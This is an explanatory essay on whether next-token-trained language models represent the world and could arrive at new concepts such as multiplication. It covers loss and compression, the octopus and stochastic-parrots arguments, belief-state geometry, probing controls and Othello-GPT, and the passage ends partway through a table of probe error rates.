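# Whether next-token prediction can produce new concepts such as multiplication, and what language models represent

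## What a language model is trained to do, and the two questions in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, and it writes answers, essays and computer programs by repeating this step. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their makers train them mainly by next-token prediction, in which an algorithm adjusts the network to give high probability to whatever comes next in a very large body of text.

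Researchers and philosophers disagree about what the network learns from this procedure. It might learn statistics about which words follow which, a large collection of shortcuts, or something closer to a model of the things people write about. They also disagree about whether a system that learns by predicting human text could arrive at a concept that the text does not contain. Multiplication is a convenient test case for both questions because it has an exact definition (for whole numbers, repeated addition), anyone can check an answer, and it is easy to imagine the writings of a people who could add but had never thought of multiplying.

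### Tokens and the loss

A language model works on tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. For any sequence of tokens, the model gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. For example, after "To be or not to", a model might give "be" the highest probability (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026).

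Training uses a measure of how bad a prediction was, called the loss. For next-token prediction, the loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the logarithm is base 2, the loss is in bits. Suppose a text contains "6 × 7 = 42", and after "6 × 7 =" the model gives "42" a probability of 0.25. The loss is −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits. It would be 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, about 10 bits for a probability of one in a thousand, and 0 for a probability of 1.

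Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that these bits are the fewest that can encode the token for a recipient who has the same model. Adding them up over a whole text gives the length of the shortest file into which the model can compress it, so predicting text better is the same as compressing it better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor on a very large body of data.

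Developers usually report the average loss per token, called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. For example, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) use it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to compare models from different years. To calculate it for the sentence "I really like chocolate", Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, looks up the probability of each word given the words before it, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. In natural logarithms, the 2 bits above become about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

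A model with a lower loss can be less accurate. A model that always ranks the correct token first, but gives it a probability of only 0.5, has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 in nine cases out of ten and 0.01 in the tenth has an average loss of about 0.68 bits, although it is confidently wrong a tenth of the time. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds more generally that perplexity does not always select the more accurate model. The loss also doesn't depend on how a model arrives at its probabilities. If a memorised times table and a working procedure for multiplication both give "42" a probability of 0.9, they have the same loss on that token.

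### Inside the network

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the output to the next layer. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that starts out the same wherever the token occurs. The layers then revise this vector to fit the context.

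The main mechanism for this is attention. For every token, a layer computes how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from those tokens, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", another of Millière and Buckner's examples, attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. To write a passage, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text.

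The weights start out random, and during training an optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss on the text just processed. They stay fixed once training stops. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they differ from one text to the next. Researchers who want to know what a model represents look mostly at the activations. For example, they might ask whether some pattern in them tracks the product of 6 and 7 while the network processes "6 × 7 =".

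### Training after pretraining

The first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, is next-token prediction on a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. It produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its data.

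Developers then fine-tune the base model on sample conversations and train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. In one early form, developers use human judgements to train a reward function, which then scores the model's outputs automatically. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that most of the data for reinforcement learning already came from AI. More recently, developers have relied heavily on rewards based on checks a program can make, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

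Long multiplication shows how reinforcement learning differs from pretraining. Suppose a forum post gives 4,817 × 362 as 1,743,574, with two digits swapped. Pretraining on that post makes the model more likely to produce the wrong answer, because that is the text that follows the problem. Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker makes the model more likely to produce the correct answer, 1,743,754, and the intermediate steps that tended to lead to it, even if no person ever wrote such steps.

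A chain of thought consists of intermediate steps that the model writes out before its answer. Each token becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model can work out 4,817 × 300, write down 1,445,100 and use that result later. OpenAI trained its 2024 o1 models to work this way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* describes how they generate and refine such steps before giving a final answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* likens more training to better intuition, and more computation at answer time to slower, more methodical thinking. A model produces a chain of thought when it runs, but reinforcement learning can make it much better at producing a useful one.

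Tool use moves part of the work outside the network. The model writes a request, such as a line of code, and the surrounding software (the "harness") runs it and adds the result to the text. When a chatbot multiplies correctly with a calculator, it has chosen the right tool, but this is poor evidence about how the network itself handles multiplication.

The phrase "only a next-token predictor" describes pretraining and the format of the output, which is still produced one token at a time. It leaves out much of what makes a 2026 model capable. Some evidence for this comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on this measure, and infers that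 OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finds a similar effect among models whose weights anyone can download. When Ivanov held the loss of the base model constant, scores on a general index of capability still rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier.

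Pretraining remains important. Raschka thinks it supplies the knowledge, the later stages let the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it. Progress in pretraining has also sped up again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the evaluation organisation METR, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. However, the code sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

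The training objective does not fully describe the resulting model, even for a base model with no further training. Some people infer that because a model's pretraining minimised prediction error, the model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy". Rejecting it removes a quick argument against sophisticated abilities in language models, but doesn't show that any given model has them. Evidence for that has to come from examining the trained network.

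Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a leading model, tested before its release that November, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians have had that proof since the 1990s, but the physics problems had no known answers to copy. Even a new answer may only combine familiar concepts in a new way, so results like these do not by themselves show that a model has formed a new concept.

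### The two questions

One question is what the trained network represents. A representation here is a pattern in the network's activations that carries information about something and that the network uses as information about that thing. A world model is a representation of the state of some domain and how that state changes, which the network uses to make predictions.

Correct answers are weak evidence on this point, because a network can reach them by an unintended method. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, recalls a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It performed well on the kind of photographs it had trained on, but its developers noticed that it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers tended to appear with malignant lesions in their data. Similarly, a language model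 might answer arithmetic questions correctly because it has memorised the small products and learned a few rules about last digits, with nothing inside it that amounts to multiplying.

The other question is whether a network can arrive at a concept that is missing from its training data. A concept here is a reusable unit of thought or representation that applies to new cases and combines with other concepts. Arriving at a new one takes more than producing new text, which language models do all the time. It also takes more than extrapolation, Millière and Buckner's term for predictions in regions where the training data offer little or no support. A model that multiplies larger numbers than any in its training text has extrapolated, though sceptics doubt that language models do this reliably. But that text already contained the idea of multiplication, and to invent the idea, a model would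 have to be trained on text that contained no multiplication.

The two questions can therefore have different answers. Ordinary training text is full of multiplication, in times tables, recipes, invoices and textbooks. A model may represent multiplication very well because it learned from those pages, and its success would not show what it would have done without them. Conversely, a crude program that tries out combinations of simpler operations could find repeated addition while representing almost nothing else about numbers. Researchers can study representation in networks that have already learned to multiply, but to test invention they need a learner that has never encountered the concept.

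Most public positions in the dispute concern representation, or understanding in a looser sense. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, holds that language models receive only the form of language and so learn only patterns in form. This view is behind the label "stochastic parrots", which comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. Sutskever, by contrast, told Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. The essayist Scott Alexander also disagrees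 with the skeptics, arguing in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that prediction shaped these systems but does not describe what happens inside them.

Of the four, Sutskever came closest to the question of invention when he suggested that a good enough predictor could work out what a person far more able than anyone in its data would do. Mitchell reports that researchers in language processing split almost evenly in a 2022 survey on whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

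## Whether predicting text requires a model of what the text is about

During pretraining, a language model has access only to text, not to the things the text describes. Sceptics argue that no amount of text can teach a model what the words are about. Others argue that a model has to learn this to predict text sufficiently well. Both arguments were originally about what training on text could achieve in principle, but experiments on trained networks now provide evidence on parts of both.

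### The octopus and the parrots

Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known version of the sceptical argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. They write this relation as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. For example, someone who hears "Open the window!" understands it by working out what the speaker wants done, and to which window.

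The argument is that a language model trains only on strings, so it receives many examples of e and none of i. Learning a relation requires some signal about both of its sides, and strings alone give no signal about intents, so the model cannot learn M from any amount of text. The same argument applies to conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across its uses, because it also connects words to things outside language.

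Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O manages small talk well, since small talk mainly serves a social purpose and only has to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it replies as B used to reply to similarly worded messages, with "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, and O cannot help. GPT-2, a language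 model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar request.

The story combines a claim about reference, that O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, with a prediction about behaviour, that O's messages will sooner or later go wrong. The prediction looks wrong for commercial models, since a model that can design working electronic devices can also advise someone on using sticks to fend off a bear. However, developers also train these models on images and with reinforcement learning, so their success does not refute a claim about systems trained only on form. O also overhears only two people, whereas a language model learns from many accounts of how people build catapults and drive off bears.

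Even if the argument succeeds for "coconut", it may not hold for multiplication. O cannot see coconuts, but it can count the pulses on the cable. If A and B exchange sums, O can check "3 + 4 = 7" against groups of pulses.

In their paper on stochastic parrots, Bender and colleagues build on the octopus argument and explain why a model's output seems meaningful. They argue that people understand one another by working out what a speaker believes and intends, and that they do this even with authors they have never met. Readers therefore do the same with text that no one wrote, and the coherence they find in a model's output is their own contribution. According to Bender and colleagues, the model produces that output without communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader. They also cite experiments in which language models did much worse on comprehension tests after researchers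 removed telltale cues from the questions.

A system could lack some of these things and have others. For example, it could track where the pieces are in a chess game without intending to tell anyone anything. Of these things, the view that language models represent what they write about requires only a model of the world, and the octopus story cannot show that they lack one.

### Replies about reference and meaning

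One reply is that a language model's words can have meaning even if the model has no mind. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) reports that Mandelkern and Linzen suggest this is possible as long as the model is part of our linguistic community. Hilary Putnam gave the example of a person who cannot tell an elm from a beech but still refers to elms with the word "elm", because the reference depends on how the whole community uses the word. A model that learned "elm" from people's writing might inherit its reference in the same way.

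This is a good answer to the charge that a model's output means nothing, but it has little bearing on what the network computes. By the same reasoning, O's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts, but O would still be no better at building a catapult. Some philosophers also reject the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein mention an argument by Lederman and Mahowald that certain outputs can be meaningful only if the model is a genuine speaker.

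Piantadosi and Hill defend a different approach, based on conceptual role. On this theory, a concept such as *north* gets its identity from its connections to other concepts, such as *south* and *map*, and from the inferences it supports. Text contains a great deal of information about such connections. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, examples pairing the names of reddish colours with the numerical values that screens use for them. GPT-3 then predicted the values for blues, which suggests that it had already learned how the colours relate to one another and needed the examples only to link those relations to the numbers.

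Goldstein and Levinstein point out that such evidence is limited because several sets of properties in the world could share the same structure, and the structure alone would not show which set the network represents. This is less of a problem for multiplication than for colour, because any operation on whole numbers that amounts to repeated addition is multiplication.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue against the general claim that language models do not represent the world, and they answer three challenges that support it. The challenge from sensory grounding is that a text-only model has no contact with cats, so nothing in it can represent cats. They reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model's activations, so a causal chain connects cats to the model. Representation also may not require direct causation. A barometer reading represents a coming storm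 because a fall in air pressure causes both, although neither causes the other. They add that a capable enough reader of text could form hypotheses about whatever produced it, as scientists do about things too small to see. They give no verdict on the octopus because the story doesn't specify what its internal states are like.

The stochastic-parrots challenge is that models are trained only to predict words and so learn only patterns of words. Goldstein and Levinstein object that human brains also learn a great deal from statistical patterns. They add that representing the world might be an effective way to predict words, just as knowing physics would help anyone guess the next word of a physics textbook. Against the claim that models merely memorise, they cite networks that handled inputs unlike their training data, including one that played Othello just as well from openings its trainers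 had withheld.

Most of these replies show only that a language model *could* represent the world. To argue that language models do, Goldstein and Levinstein rely on studies of networks' activations, and they acknowledge that some of those studies are evidence against this. The reply about physics textbooks goes further, because it gives a reason to expect training to produce such representations. The strength of that reason depends on how much a model of the subject matter would lower the loss, and on whether training would find such a model.

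### Prediction as compression

Arithmetic coding is a standard technique for compressing text using a model's predictions. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the token that occurs, divides that part in the same way, and repeats this to the end of the text. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that occurred, and the number of bits needed to specify a point inside it is about the sum of the model's losses on those tokens. A model with an average loss of L bits per token can therefore be used to compress text to about L bits per token.

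Short codes depend on regularities, and some regularities in text come from the things the text describes. Take a list of all 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers. A predictor without any information about how the answers were produced would need close to 20 bits for each, or some 16 million bits in total. A program for long multiplication needs perhaps a few thousand bits and can produce every answer without any more, so the shortest description of the list includes the procedure that generated it.

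Sutskever told Patel that predicting text well means understanding the reality behind it, which extends this reasoning from sums to everything people write about. If a witness statement depends on what the witness saw, a model that can infer what happened will predict the rest of the statement better than one that has learned only how witnesses tend to talk.

Text may be especially good for this kind of learning. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, notes that *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, little more than half a minute of very low-quality video. The novel leaves out most visual detail and keeps the facts people care about. A model that predicts text can therefore focus on those facts, while a model that predicts video must also predict details such as small changes in light.

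The compression argument shows that a model of the subject matter would lower the loss, but not that training produces such a model. The reduction may be tiny. If one token in a million is the answer to a hard multiplication, saving 10 bits on each answer lowers the average loss by only 0.00001 bits. A network can also get some of the saving from partial rules. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and a network that has learned this rule saves about 3 of the 20 bits without being able to multiply.

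The argument also gives some support to the claim that prediction can produce new concepts, but only limited support. Suppose that people who can add but have never thought of multiplying keep accounts in which six payments of 7 come to 42. A predictor that could multiply would save bits on the total, even though none of them had the concept, but a predictor that added the sevens one at a time would save exactly as many. Training therefore rewards a correct total without favouring a predictor that treats "six sevens" as an operation of its own.

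### A worked example

A simpler case shows what the best predictor must track. Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly, recording H for heads and T for tails. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The predictor receives only the letters.

Suppose the first two letters are HH. The first coin produces this with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Both coins were equally likely at the start, so the probability that this is the first coin is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988. The probability of another head is 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or 0.890. The best forecast therefore depends on which coin the person is probably tossing, even though there is no mention of a coin in the record.

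Predictors that use less of this information still do fairly well:

| What the predictor uses | Average loss per toss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always gives 0.5) | 1.00 bits |
| The last toss | 0.68 bits |
| The last two tosses | 0.59 bits |
| The probability of each coin, given all tosses so far | about 0.47 bits on a long record |

A predictor that expects something like the last result again can achieve about 60% of the possible improvement without a model of the coin. Only predictors that use more of the record can achieve the rest. A model might learn only the simple rule if its training stopped early or its network was too small to learn more. Sutskever's claim is therefore most secure for the best possible predictor, and real models fall short of that by an unknown amount.

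### Belief states in trained transformers

Researchers call the probabilities of 0.988 and 0.012 a belief state. The term is statistical and does not imply a conscious opinion. More generally, suppose a process has hidden states and, at each step, emits a token and moves to another state with fixed probabilities. Such a process is a hidden Markov model. An observer who sees only the tokens can update the belief state with the rule

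η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here η lists the current probability of each hidden state, and T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting token x while moving from each state to every state, including itself. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add to one. In the coin example, the hidden state is the coin, which never changes. Each head multiplies the first probability by 0.9 and the second by 0.1, so after the division (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.9, 0.1) and then (0.988, 0.012).

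Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, asked whether next-token prediction leads a transformer to represent belief states. They trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Every belief state of this process is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, and the theory predicts that the reachable points form a fractal. The researchers recorded the 64 activations in the network's last layer at each position in the text, then used linear regression to find the two-dimensional view that best matched the predicted beliefs. The fractal appeared in this view, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed towards the centre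 of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the shape.

That result could also arise if the network stored only forecasts for the next token, because in this process, as with the two coins, every belief state gives a different forecast. Shai and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Many of its 36 belief states give identical forecasts for the next token. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between forecasts (R² = 0.31), so the network represented differences between belief states that don't affect the next-token forecast.

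These distinctions matter for later predictions. A predictor needs the first bit to work out the third, even though the first bit doesn't help predict the second. Minimising the loss over a whole text therefore favours keeping information that helps predict distant tokens, although each prediction covers only one token. This follows from a theorem for recurrent networks, which compress everything they have processed into a single state. Transformers can use attention to retrieve earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues propose it for transformers as a hypothesis, which their results support.

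The 2024 experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and no more than three tokens. They showed that the information was present in the activations, but not that the network used it. Later work has partly addressed whether it does. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes an algorithm that attention can use to carry out a restricted form of the updating rule. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained transformers on the joint output of simple simulated agents that react to each other. The networks represented beliefs about each agent in a separate part of their activations. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the forecasts moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. This replacement did not work well for some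 other processes.

Those networks had trained only on the artificial process. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six openly available language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, on sequences of 20,000 letters. The sequences were generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to occur in the training data. The language models learned to predict the letters with no change to their weights. They were typically about as accurate as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters, so accuracy alone could not rule out that they were using such a rule. But a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that extracts information from the activations, recovered the belief states with a peak R² of between 0.83 and 0.99. Changing the activations to encode a different belief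 state generally shifted the predictions to match it, while encoding a random one did not. Balcells and colleagues caution that a belief state contains the forecast for the next token, which might explain why their interventions changed the predictions.

Ordinary prose is harder to study, because nobody can write down its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known hidden state by nudging a language model's activations in one of eight directions while it wrote ordinary text. The directions were ordered in a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same from one token to the next but occasionally moved to a neighbour. A small transformer trained from scratch on this text tracked the probability of each direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the active direction jumped at random among the eight,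 reached 0.41 on the same ring-ordered text. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising the current direction, and the rest from having learned how one follows another. Clearer evidence that the first network had learned the ring came from its average activations for the eight directions, which fitted the true order better than any of the 2,519 other possible orders. The control network showed no such pattern. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for belief states that arise from natural text in large pretrained models, and calls its findings preliminary.

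The evidence is strong for small networks trained on artificial processes and suggestive for large models. It gives good reason to think that next-token prediction can teach a network more than which tokens follow which. Goldstein and Levinstein go further. They suggest that models form hypotheses about what lies behind a text, and they take the 2024 results as support.

Bender and Koller's point about reference still holds in a narrower form after these results. Prediction can recover the hidden causes of a text only as far as they affect the text. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and the theory predicts only that a network will represent the states of a minimal one. If two archipelagos sent statistically identical messages, one about coconuts and the other about a different fruit, O would end up with the same belief states for both. This is hardly a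 restriction for multiplication, since an operation that gave the same answers as multiplication to every problem in every text would be multiplication.

### What a system is trained to do and what it is

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses an analogy with the human brain to argue that calling an AI "just a next-token predictor" confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. The genome could not hold everything a person needs, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, they learn largely by predicting the next sensory input and correcting their errors. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding.

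In one of Alexander's examples, a child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Later, adding two numbers does not feel to the child like guessing what a teacher will say. Similarly, pretraining could give a network a mechanism that actually adds numbers.

Alexander's example from inside a model is Anthropic's study of how Claude predicts the next line break in fixed-width text, which is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position along a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space. It compares this count with the line's width by what amounts to rotating such curves. No one would have guessed this mechanism from the training objective. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, likewise accepts that engineers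 build language models by next-token prediction but argues that this description alone leaves simple questions about their output unanswered.

The parallel with brains depends on predictive coding, which is an influential but not established theory of how the brain learns. Alexander calls it a close but inexact analogue of next-token prediction and allows that differences between the two prediction tasks could matter. The main difference, and the one that concerns Bender and Koller, is that a child who predicts the teacher's words can also see the teacher hold up six fingers.

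Neither Alexander's comparison nor the objection to the redescription fallacy shows that a model of the world has formed, because evolution also produces shortcuts. In an example that Goldstein and Levinstein take from the philosophy of mind, evolution favored toads that caught flies, and this gave toads perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. These states are useful because most such objects near a toad are flies. A network trained on arithmetic might likewise learn a rule that works for most of the sums people write down. Alexander's claim that the inside of a language model "probably looks like a world-model" is a conjecture about the result of training.

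### LeCun's case against token prediction

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) divides the argument of LeCun's 2022 position paper into two parts. The first is that language models cannot plan by working out what different actions would lead to, because they predict tokens and not states of the world. The second is that developers should replace them with a different design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Given an observation and an action, a JEPA system predicts an abstract internal description of the next observation, without having to predict every detail a camera would record. It can compare actions by predicting their results.

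Dubois answers the first part by arguing that a language model whose inputs and outputs are tokens could still have a model of the world in its activations, as experiments on networks trained on Othello and chess moves suggest. Dubois also argues that a chain of thought lets a language model plan further ahead without any change to its architecture.

Dubois supports this with a formal argument. A world model has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for how actions change states. A language model fits this scheme if the state is the text so far, the action is the choice of a token, and the rule is to add that token to the end. This is correct but proves very little, because the scheme also fits a program that picks words at random. By the same standard, the octopus has a world model of the cable. Stronger support has to come from the experiments on activations, and they show only that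 some networks keep track of a state, which is just part of what planning requires.

Dubois answers the second part by describing several designs between next-token prediction and JEPA. Some models predict several tokens at once, which in one study raised scores on a programming benchmark by 15%. Others predict a summary of the text to come, or their own next internal state. All of these can train on ordinary text. A full JEPA system needs records of observations, actions and outcomes, and Dubois estimates that about a billion such samples exist, compared with some ten trillion tokens of text.

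Dubois concedes that present language models cannot do the planning LeCun ultimately wants. The two disagree mostly about whether developers can get there step by step. Rothschild's comparison of text with video counts against LeCun on a related point, since it suggests that text has been the more productive source of general reasoning because it leaves so much out. But text also leaves out much of what a robot needs to know about moving objects. LeCun's objection is therefore stronger for physical skills than for multiplication, where a written calculation can contain every state and every step.

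### What the loss leaves open

Networks that work differently inside can have the same loss. For the process with two random bits and a third that depends on them, Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights. It predicts the sequence perfectly, but its activations do not contain the belief states in the linear form that the trained networks developed. Training led to one solution, although another had an equally low loss.

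*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the training process matters. The researchers combined the outputs of five hidden processes into single tokens, with nothing in the data to show that there were five. A network that tracked every combination of hidden states would need 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each process separately would need 10. Trained transformers used about 10, even when they had room for many more. The researchers then made the processes depend on one another, so that tracking them separately made the predictions worse. The networks still learned the separate representation early in training, as if the processes were independent, and only gradually expanded it.

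A lookup table is the opposite extreme from a compact model. Millière and Buckner recall a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds an intelligent conversation by finding each reply in a giant database of possible exchanges. Real language models cannot work entirely this way, because they have limited capacity for memorising and produce text that does not occur in their training data. On a narrow enough task, however, a table is possible. Suppose two networks train on records of up to ten tosses of the coins described above. One keeps only the number of heads minus the number of tails, d, and calculates the odds on the first coin as 9ᵈ to 1. The other stores a separate forecast for each of the 1,023 possible records of nine tosses or fewer. Both reach the lowest possible loss. Someone could tell them apart by asking for a forecast after the tenth toss, for which the table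 has no entry, or by changing the stored value of d and checking whether the forecast changes with it.

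## How researchers look for a world model inside a network

Changing the stored value of d can tell the two coin networks apart, but only if researchers know where the network stores it. Nobody decides where a trained network stores things, so researchers search its activations for a pattern that matches the fact they are interested in. They check that the search itself did not create the match, then change the pattern to see whether the output changes to match. Most of the early experiments used board games, because researchers could work out the true position after every move and compare it with what they found.

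### Probes and controls

To build a probe, researchers run a trained network on many inputs, record its activations and label each recording with the fact they want to find, such as the contents of one square of a board. They then train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations and test it on new examples. The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with at least one extra layer.

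A probe's high accuracy is weak evidence by itself that a network represents something, because the probe may have computed it. Suppose that after "6 × 7 =" a network's activations contain only the two factors. A powerful enough probe could learn the times table from its labelled training examples and output 42, although the network never calculated the product.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how serious this problem is. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorising the tags. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. A nonlinear probe was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two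 scores its selectivity. The nonlinear probe's selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high score on parts of speech is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

Another control is to train the same probe on a network of the same design whose weights are still random, and measure how much better the probe does on the trained network. Random weights scramble the input but preserve much of the information in it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying quantity from a random network if the network is wide enough. In their simulation, about 100 random features were enough to recover two hidden variables almost perfectly. When they ran the regression backwards, predicting the activations from the hidden variables, the variables explained up to 99% of the variation in a trained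 network but only about 20% in a random one. They worked with simulations and vision models, but their warning applies to language models too.

### Interventions

A probe that passes these checks shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The probe is a separate program and plays no part in the network's predictions. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained networks on data where some property of the sentences never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read that property from the activations.

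To test whether the network uses the information a probe finds, researchers keep the input the same but change the activations until the probe gives a different reading. They then let the network finish its calculation and check whether its output changes to match the new reading. In the multiplication example, they would alter the activations after "6 × 7 =" until the probe reads 48, and check whether the network then answers 48. If it still answers 42, it probably gets its answer in some other way. An answer of 17 would not show use either, because damaging a network also changes its output.

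Researchers can also delete information from a language model's activations. Millière and Buckner describe a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues, who erased the information about singular and plural. The model then became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. For example, agreement requires "The keys to the cabinet" to continue with "are", because the subject is "keys" and not "cabinet".

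### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not, directly, who holds them.

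Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as E3 or D6, one for each square that is empty at the start. The researchers gave the network only these lists of moves, and no information about the rules, the discs or the shape of the board, not even that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

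The move that the network rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% of the time after training on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

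They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the error rate at the best layer of each network.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
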